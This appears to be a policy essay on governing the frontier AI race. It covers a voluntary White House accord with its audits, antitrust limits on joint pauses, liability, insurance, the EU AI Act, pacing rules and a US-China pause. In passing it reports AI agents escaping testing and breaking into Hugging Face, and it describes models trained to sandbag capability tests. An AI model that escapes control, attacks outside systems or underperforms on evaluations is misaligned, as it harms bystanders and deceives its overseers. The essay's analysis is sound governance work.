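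On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls and audits. The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. The table combines that account with the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

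| Layer | What each company agreed to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from entering computer systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the faults | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
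| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all the others and make sure that the company fixes what they find | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord contains no penalties, does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, and does not require companies to publish their auditors' findings. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump told reporters that until then the accord was "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Seventeen days earlier, Sacks had dared two of the companies to slow down, but signing the accord did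 not commit either of them to do so.

The layers deal mostly with internal failures and are well suited to them. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from an internal team and an outside auditor does not depend on those executives to pass on warnings.

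### What the signatories have done since

The White House soon created a body to follow up on the accord. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead it. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reported that it had begun work in mid-October and told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models.

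The companies met the task force on 3 December and agreed to the dates in the table. A statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits them to having minimum standards, but they only "will aim" to hold the board meetings. Stan points out that all of these commitments remain voluntary.

The value of an audit also depends on who does it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord on this point and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm, Schellman, sells such audits and would gain from strict rules about who may do them, but the question is a good one because the accord accepts any independent "auditor or evaluator". One company could hire specialists who spend months with its unreleased models, while another hires an accountancy firm to check its paperwork.

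Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord in some ways, Anthropic by postponing its next training run and OpenAI with its safety cases and central halt. But the accord did nothing to prevent either company from releasing a stronger model in November (Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, respectively). Those models were probably far along in development when the accord was signed, so their release is weak evidence about whether it has changed anyone's plans.

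The clearest new commitments for Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now runs xAI, are the shared deadlines, all of which fall within the next two months. By February it should be known which companies have named an auditor, though perhaps not what the auditor has found.

### Safer but faster

Gan applied the racing model described earlier to the accord. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because each developer may still choose its own speed and gains as much as before by arriving first. Audits can reduce the danger only by leading developers to do more or better safety work.

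In the calculation mentioned earlier, raising every developer's share of computing power for safety research from 5% to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, partly because the developers respond by racing faster, raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, which is all the computing power they have left. In the model, a developer keeps speeding up as long as a month's delay would remove less danger than its 8.3% hurdle. More safety work leaves less danger for a delay to remove, so the developer can go faster before it reaches the hurdle.

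The faster race explains only part of the disappointing result. Gan's formulas imply that if the developers had kept capability research at 50%, the risk would have been about 46%. Racing faster therefore undoes roughly a quarter of the improvement. Much of the rest comes from the assumption that five times the computing power produces safety knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. If extra computing power speeds up safety research more than that, audits could achieve more. But Gan also finds that the same 25% share would reduce the risk to 4.1% if a common rule also set the developers' speed.

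The accord doesn't require anyone to spend 25% on safety, and the model leaves out monitoring, which makes up most of the accord. Good monitoring might well have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, however fast OpenAI was working. The calculation is best read as a limit on what safety spending can do about a race. It is little help in predicting whether the accord will prevent accidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

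### What rivals may lawfully agree

The companies would find it harder to agree on a limit on speed than on audits, partly because of antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms.

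Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains why a joint pause is among the hardest cases under antitrust law. However good the pause's purpose, competitors would be agreeing to produce less for a time, and restricting output is a classic antitrust violation. The table draws mainly on Felstead's analysis.

| What developers do | Probable legal position |
|---|---|
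| One pauses by its own decision | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Several test each other's models, or share safety research and incident reports | Probably lawful under the rule of reason, but riskier if they exchange commercial secrets |
| Several write open safety standards | Probably lawful, if the standards don't control prices or output |
| Several agree to pause or to limit their speed | Risky, because a court may see a restriction of output |
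| Several fix prices or divide up customers | Illegal |

The difference between a company's own decision and an agreement with a rival can be small. OpenAI's charter contains an old promise that if a careful rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead thinks that a promise merely to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision. But OpenAI would need the rival's consent to assist it, and the two companies would then have an agreement.

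Legal uncertainty can deter companies even from collaboration that courts would allow. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on what developers may do together. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already public. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators may have kept them from going further. Another possible reason is that neither would have been eager to show a competitor its next product.

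Congress or the regulators could remove much of the doubt. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge qualifying joint research projects under the rule of reason, and it limits the antitrust damages companies can face. It excludes agreements that restrict output, but Felstead suggests that Congress could add a narrow exception for temporary pauses tied to a specific danger. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyberattacks.

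The Justice Department and the FTC, which withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, could act sooner by issuing new ones that cover AI safety. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal, now chairs the FTC and helps lead the White House task force. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for its view of a planned agreement.

The proposal that has advanced furthest would not help with a pause. Kitson reports that this proposal, by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, has been added to a defence bill. It would exempt the sharing of data about biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, but most such sharing is probably lawful already.

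Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to some kinds of cooperation, but it gives developers little reason to avoid others. Altman and Lehane both said in September that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. They are right about audits, standards and incident reports. Assuming the same about a joint limit on development speed would be risky, even if the White House welcomed the limit, because a president's approval does not change the statute and customers can sue as well as the government.

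Alaga and Schuett suggest a way around the antitrust problem, in which each developer separately promises a third party, such as an industry body, that it will pause when told to. They add that they are not antitrust experts. Courts have sometimes treated separate contracts with the same middleman as a single agreement between rivals, so developers would be wise to get legal advice before relying on this approach.

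### Two industries that policed themselves

Two American industries tried to regulate themselves after disasters, with very different results. Chemical companies set up Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of their trade association promised to follow shared codes on pollution and safety, but the association had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

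Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than chemical companies outside the programme. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), covering 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants. A likely explanation is that members benefited from the programme's reputation whether or not they did the work it required.

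Responsible Care may have done better on accidents. In a separate paper, the same two economists found that it made accidents at members' plants less likely. An explosion damages the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If that explains the difference, voluntary programmes work better on harms that companies already have reason to prevent than on externalities.

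American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO sends inspectors, many of them on loan from other operators, to every plant. It grades each plant and shows the grades to the industry's chief executives, so that poor performers are embarrassed in front of their peers. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, also tightened its rules in those years, so the drop can't be attributed to INPO alone.

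*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* attributes INPO's greater success to its agreement with the federal regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose real penalties. Responsible Care had nothing comparable. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO and the regulator worked together. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its managers were not fit to fix the problems, and the company's top two executives soon left.

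Nuclear operators also met more of the five conditions than AI developers do. Each knew that another serious accident anywhere might close every plant in the country. Most sold electricity in separate territories, so a careless operator could not take customers from a careful one. AI developers may also fear a shared disaster, but they compete for the same customers.

The accord goes further than Responsible Care did at first, since it includes outside audits and a board committee. But its auditors' criticism would be easier to ignore than INPO's, because each company chooses its own auditor, companies don't have to compare results, and no regulator with the power to stop work backs the auditor. The FTC's role in the task force may help a little. The agency can act against companies that deceive the public, so a company that promised an audit and never arranged one would run a legal risk.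 However, a company that arranged the audit, received a bad report and carried on would still have kept most of its commitments.

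## What can only binding rules supply?

A law can penalize a developer for ignoring bad audit results, which helps with internal failures. It can also hold every developer to the same limit at once. The White House accord does not attempt this, and no company can do it for its rivals. At the end of 2026, several laws punish individual companies' lapses, but none sets a common pace for all developers.

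### Making a developer pay for its own lapses

Suppose monitoring would cost a developer $20 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 1% (the figures are invented). It would prevent an average of $40 million of harm a year. If outsiders bear that harm, the developer saves $20 million a year by not monitoring, but if a court would make the developer pay for it, monitoring leaves the developer $20 million a year better off on average. Rivals' behaviour doesn't affect this calculation, so liability suits internal failures.

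The break-in at Hugging Face would be a fairly easy case, because the victim is known and OpenAI has published an account of what its agents did. Ordinary users rarely have the money or evidence to sue, but governments can sue on their behalf. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own state's courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that it then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. Judging by the headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the suits also concern the company's agents.

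OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young people that many other AI products lack, and that it would like industry-wide policies. The first claim weakens the second, because if OpenAI could build better protections than its rivals, it did not need a common rule to do so.

The FTC can also act without waiting for a victim to sue. In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each demand runs to 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes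 to its models' design.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive conduct. A charge of deception depends on what a company told people, so a developer can avoid one by being more careful or by promising less. Several developers have already weakened their promises to pause, and an agency that punishes only broken promises gives the others a reason to do the same. The power over unfair conduct doesn't depend on promises, but it is meant to protect consumers, who aren't involved when a company runs a test on its own servers.

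### Inspection under the EU's AI Act

European law relies less on promises. Under the AI Act, developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes how the powers of the Commission's AI Office escalate. The office can first demand documents. If those are not enough, it can examine the model, and the European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and ask for source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in an extreme case, to take the model off the European market. If the developer offers a remedy during this process, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. The developer could not then drop its voluntary promise if a rival got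 ahead.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and the company can appeal to the EU's highest court. The same maximum applies to a company that withholds information or gives misleading answers.

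The power to demand documents could matter more than the fines. OpenAI limited its outside investigators to the week around the break-in, but a regulator with legal powers doesn't have to accept the company's choice of dates. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Its first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

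Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The Act exempts research, and both sets of escapes happened during testing, so some lawyers argue that it does not cover them. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, European law protects customers from a dangerous model but does little for bystanders whose servers the model attacks before its release. Taking a model off the market would not help those bystanders either, since OpenAI never planned to sell the research models it was testing.

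The AI Office is also small. Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and doubts that its planned staff and budget are adequate. A company can probably expect close attention after a public accident, but less before one.

### Where liability stops working

In the example above, monitoring paid for itself because the developer expected to bear the whole cost of an accident. The next table changes that assumption and keeps the other figures.

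| What the developer would pay after a $1 billion accident | Average yearly saving from monitoring | Is the monitoring worth $20 million to it? |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $40 million | Yes |
| A quarter, because most victims cannot show which model harmed them | $10 million | No |
| A quarter, because a court splits the bill among four developers | $10 million | No |
| $300 million, because that is all it has | $12 million | No |

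Harm can be spread so widely that nobody sues. Suppose AI makes fraudulent emails a little more convincing and a million people lose $50 each. The total is $50 million, but no victim will hire a lawyer over $50, and few could find out which company's model wrote the email. State attorneys general can sue for all the victims, but they still have to show whose model it was.

Competition is harder for liability to address. Suppose a developer cuts short its tests of a model because a rival has just released one, and the developer's model then causes an accident. A court can make the developer pay damages, but it will not hold the rival liable for the pressure its release created. In Gan's racing model, the nearest equivalent of perfect liability is to make each developer account for all the danger it creates. That still leaves a 33% chance of catastrophe, mostly because the developers keep competing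 to finish first. A common rule would remove that competition too.

The largest accidents would cost more than any developer has. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it could not pay what a court might order. Because such a company can lose no more than it owns, it takes less care than it would if it had to pay in full. If a catastrophe killed everyone, no court would remain to order payment.

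### What insurers could add

A legal duty to insure would mean victims were paid even if the developer went bankrupt. It might also prevent some accidents, since an insurer that expects to pay for them has a reason to inspect its customers, charge the careless ones more and refuse the worst. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident, so insurance can also make it careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* collects cases of both effects. Some insurers have enforced private safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged them to comply superficially and hide information.

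Ordinary insurance policies would cover little of an AI catastrophe. They almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout for any one event. By the paper's estimate, even a company that combined several of the largest available policies could buy at most about $20 billion of cover.

When the paper appeared in 2025, a bill of that size would not have ruined Google or Meta but would probably have bankrupted most AI start-ups. It was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic would have survived it. Anthropic can probably raise much more now, since Curi reports that it was pitching investors in October 2026 on one of the largest share offerings in history.

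The paper recommends a narrow requirement that the largest developers insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own together. No company could use an insurer that it alone owns, because it would then be inspecting itself. Under joint ownership, every developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would have a reason to want strict inspections. The insurer's conditions would apply to all of them, so this arrangement comes closer to a common rule than liability does.

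An insurance requirement would still not cover human extinction. The paper suggests that precautions against insurable disasters might also make the worst ones less likely, which is plausible if both come from the same weaknesses. Its author works for a company that insures AI risks and might gain from the requirement, though the company did not fund the research.

### Approval before sale

In 1937, an American company sold a liquid form of a widely used drug after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. Because this rule binds every company, one that tests carefully does not lose customers to one that skips the tests.

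*Certified Safe* (2024), which recounts this history, proposes something similar for frontier AI, based on how American regulators certify aircraft. A developer would need permission before training any model above a set amount of computing power, and would have to pass an agreed list of experiments before releasing it. Amodei also uses aviation as his example, but this proposal goes further than his by covering models that a developer never releases. The paper acknowledges that this is difficult because a company might quietly use an unapproved model in-house.

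An approval requirement removes the temptation to skip tests, but a developer whose models pass can still build the next one as fast as it likes, so limiting the speed of development requires a different kind of rule.

### Four ways to slow every developer

In August 2026, a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" statement by AI company staff, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Gan's scenario, described four such rules, which it called tentative, in *How to pace the US frontier*. The figures in the table are examples from that work.

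| Option | What every developer must do | How outsiders would check | How a developer might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all its computing power to serve customers, so that none is left for building stronger models | Auditors confirm that nothing else is running | Stockpile training data to use when the pause ends |
| Minimum shares | Use at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Auditors inside the company trace how it uses its computers | Buy back training data from a friendly customer, or present capability research as safety research |
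| Lag on research models | Use only models that finished training at least nine months ago to help with AI research | Auditors review what the newer models are doing | Describe research help as testing or safety work |
| Risk cap | Keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below 1% a month | Several outside assessors, with the access of an employee, estimate the risk | Persuade or pressure the assessors |

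The group would start with the pause, because it is the simplest to impose, and move to either the minimum shares or the lag as soon as auditors were ready. It thinks the risk cap is the best rule in the long run but the hardest to administer well.

Publication is meant to solve a problem with the minimum shares. Auditors often cannot tell safety research from capability research, because much of the work is both. But if a developer must publish everything it does with that 25%, its rivals also benefit from any capability research it sneaks in. The drawback is that a company may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less useful. The group would therefore begin with about 5% and let auditors approve some exceptions.

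Regulators would also measure models' abilities and tighten the shares if progress was still too fast. A developer could train its model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this, for instance by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears.

People who doubt that AI will soon transform AI research have a reason to support the lag. If they are right, a nine-month-old model is nearly as useful as a new one, so the rule does little to slow progress. If they are wrong, new models are much more useful and the rule slows progress a great deal, which is when slowing matters most.

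A cap of 1% a month permits a lot of risk. Three companies that each stayed exactly at the cap for 17 months would together run about a 40% chance of catastrophe. The group acknowledges that American aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and that even 1% a month may be very hard to achieve. Nobody can check such an estimate against experience, because there would be no second attempt after a failure. An assessor under pressure could therefore report 0.9% where an honest judgement would be 3%, and bias would be difficult to prove.

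These rules also differ in what they leave uncertain, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Minimum shares largely determine how long development takes, but the remaining danger is uncertain because nobody knows how much protection safety research provides. A risk cap fixes the level of danger but leaves the length of the delay unknown.

A regulator might want to promise both a cap on risk and a limit on delay. In Gan's scenario, the final AI system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows without further safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. That would take about 17 months if the developer devoted all its computing power to safety. Development normally takes 18 months, and the regulator allows 12 more. Both promises look possible in those 30 months, but if safety research were only half as productive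 as Gan assumes, the regulator could not keep both under any rule and would have to accept either more danger or more delay.

### The law in December 2026

None of the four options is law anywhere. The table shows the main measures that are in force, and one that failed.

| Measure | Status | What the government can compel |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
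| EU AI Act | Enforceable against developers of advanced models since August 2026 | Documents, access to models, safety measures, withdrawal from the market and fines |
| President Trump's executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Nothing, though developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release |
| American export controls | Used against Anthropic in June 2026 | Withdrawal of particular models |
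| Senate bill for mandatory review of models | Blocked on 29 September 2026 | Nothing |

SB 53 has one advantage over European law for preventing another incident like the one at Hugging Face, because it expressly requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. However, its penalties are weak. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.01% of the $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI projected for 2025. So the law probably works mainly by making companies' practices public.

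The American government has more power than its voluntary framework suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that developers now need permission in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

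The episode in June shows that a government can stop a frontier model within days, but it did so without a common rule. Two of Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days while its competitors kept selling theirs. A developer that fears such treatment has a reason to please officials as well as to be careful. A rule meant to correct a competitive failure has to apply to every company, on terms each can read in advance.

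The Senate bill would have imposed binding rules, a step in that direction. Its opponents blocked it on the same day that Trump and the companies signed the White House accord, which is voluntary.

### How long could America slow down alone?

American law does not bind developers in China. One argument is that if American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, China will take the lead, and the world will face the same danger with a different government in charge of it. On this view, American companies can slow down only while they remain ahead.

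The AI Futures Project puts that lead at about four to eight months. It thinks China would need roughly a year to catch up if American developers stopped altogether, because much Chinese progress comes from copying and there would be nothing new to copy. Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American models and use methods that Americans discovered.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this reasoning to a country that starts six months behind the leader and at first owes 81% of its progress to the leader. That country also needs 12 months to catch up, but this does not confirm the 12-month estimate, because Gan took both time figures from the AI Futures Project and calculated the 81% from them. An independent measurement of how much Chinese developers learn from American ones would be more useful than another model.

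A year could still be useful. The AI Futures Project adds that American developers cannot yet protect their models from theft by states. If they race ahead, China may steal the result soon afterwards, so they might end up with a longer lead by slowing down and improving their security.

The choice of rule also depends on whether China keeps racing. The AI Futures Project objects to fixed shares of computing power because they use up most of the delay early, while models are still fairly weak. It would rather save the delay for the end, when the danger is greatest and better models can help with safety research. But in Gan's scenario, if the follower keeps racing, slowing down late lets the follower catch up when both countries have very powerful AI. The risk cap and the lag on research models then lower the risk from American AI but raise the risk to the world. Fixed shares avoid some of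 this problem by spreading the delay more evenly, so the rule that the AI Futures Project considers best may be the wrong one for a country acting alone.

### What would an agreement with China need?

If the United States and China both slowed down, neither would have to end its slowdown when its lead ran out. The AI Futures Project has described an agreement in which the two countries pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its computing power and opens its research to the other. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only at audited sites.

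Checking a government is harder than checking a company, because a government can build secret data centres and tamper with equipment. The group suggests devices that monitor traffic between chips, and machines altered to run models but not train them. Neither is ready for use on this scale. Without them, both countries might have to switch off most of their AI chips during a pause.

Gan asks how long such a pause could last. Each country accepts inspections only while their burden is smaller than its benefit from the pause, and the inspections must be good enough to detect cheating in time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater can catch up faster. In Gan's example, a follower that starts cheating when the pause begins needs 12 months to reach the paused leader, but one that starts two years later needs less than six. Detecting it in time then takes more monitoring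 than the pause is worth.

| Change to the example | How long both countries gain from keeping the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | About 19 months |
| Both do more safety research, and each can verify it | About 25 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | About 32 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The agreement never starts |

None of these periods is close to the five years that the AI Futures Project has in mind, although combining cheaper monitoring with more safety research would help. The number of months depends on payoffs that Gan assumed, so it is not a forecast. The more reliable lesson is that negotiators should plan for stricter inspections every year, or limit the growth of computing power as well.

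The politics may be harder than the engineering. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, considers enforceable agreements untenable for now. In its view, the United States sees no reason to accept foreign limits on companies it can regulate itself, and China cannot accept outside inspection of its models and training. The institute expects serious cooperation only after a crisis, as happened with American drug law. But rivals have accepted inspection before. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons and verified compliance while each was preparing for war with the other.

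### Who would gain from the rules?

Opponents of binding rules often suspect the companies that ask for them, as David Sacks did when he spoke of "regulatory capture". That suspicion is reasonable for some of the proposals. Whoever leads when a pause begins still leads when it ends. Months of compulsory testing cost a large company a small part of its revenue and might ruin a small one. A single insurer owned by today's leading companies could set terms that a newcomer couldn't meet.

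Lawmakers can reduce this danger by exempting small companies, as California did when it limited SB 53's main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Much of the industry's lobbying has also sought weaker rules. Chatham House reports that the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier. It also reports that France and Germany secured softer requirements for these models in the AI Act, citing competitiveness. This is evidence against the idea that established companies are eager for regulation, although a company can oppose strict rules in general and still want the ones that hurt its rivals.

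Regulators can also become dependent on the companies they oversee, and a rule that only those companies understand will tend to suit them. Chatham House points out that regulators lack the computers and specialists to examine frontier models themselves, and mostly rely on what developers tell them.

Officials can also abuse the rules. A government could use risk assessments against a company it disliked, because they depend on judgement, whereas limits on computing power apply to every developer alike. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious weakness of the option it prefers. Anthropic has already warned investors that it expects more than its share of government scrutiny. Amodei's proposal calls for safeguards against political favouritism but doesn't explain how they would work.

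Slowing AI also delays its benefits. Gan estimates the loss under a rule that requires a developer to spend its first months entirely on safety research and then build its models on the usual schedule. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, customers lose about 4% of the value they would have received from AI over five years. If it is barely productive enough for the rule to work, they lose 13% and receive nothing for the first two years, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Few people would refuse that trade, but someone who thinks the original risk is 2% would be giving up much the same benefits for very little safety.

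In his essay, Amodei cites the regulation of drugs, cars and aircraft as a model for regulating AI. He later complains that American and European regulators take seven or eight years to approve a drug, partly because they assume that most new drugs will fail, and he asks them to move faster on medicines discovered with AI. He may be right on both counts, but a regulator that started out quick and well informed about AI could become just as slow.

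Governments are also competing in the race that these rules are supposed to restrain. Chatham House says that political leaders in both the United States and China are pursuing AI for economic and military advantage, and that the American administration preferred to shield the industry from regulation. The June order against Anthropic shows that officials will sometimes intervene anyway, but it was a single action against one company, not a decision to slow the race.

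Even the AI Futures Project would let the American government relax the risk cap if China sped up. OpenAI's safety framework contained a similar clause about careless competitors. This exception is open to the same abuse, because a government that wants to go faster can always find some sign that its rival is doing so. A national law would stop American developers from using one another as an excuse, but their government could still use China. The law would also do little if it exempted government projects, because developers could keep racing under military contracts.
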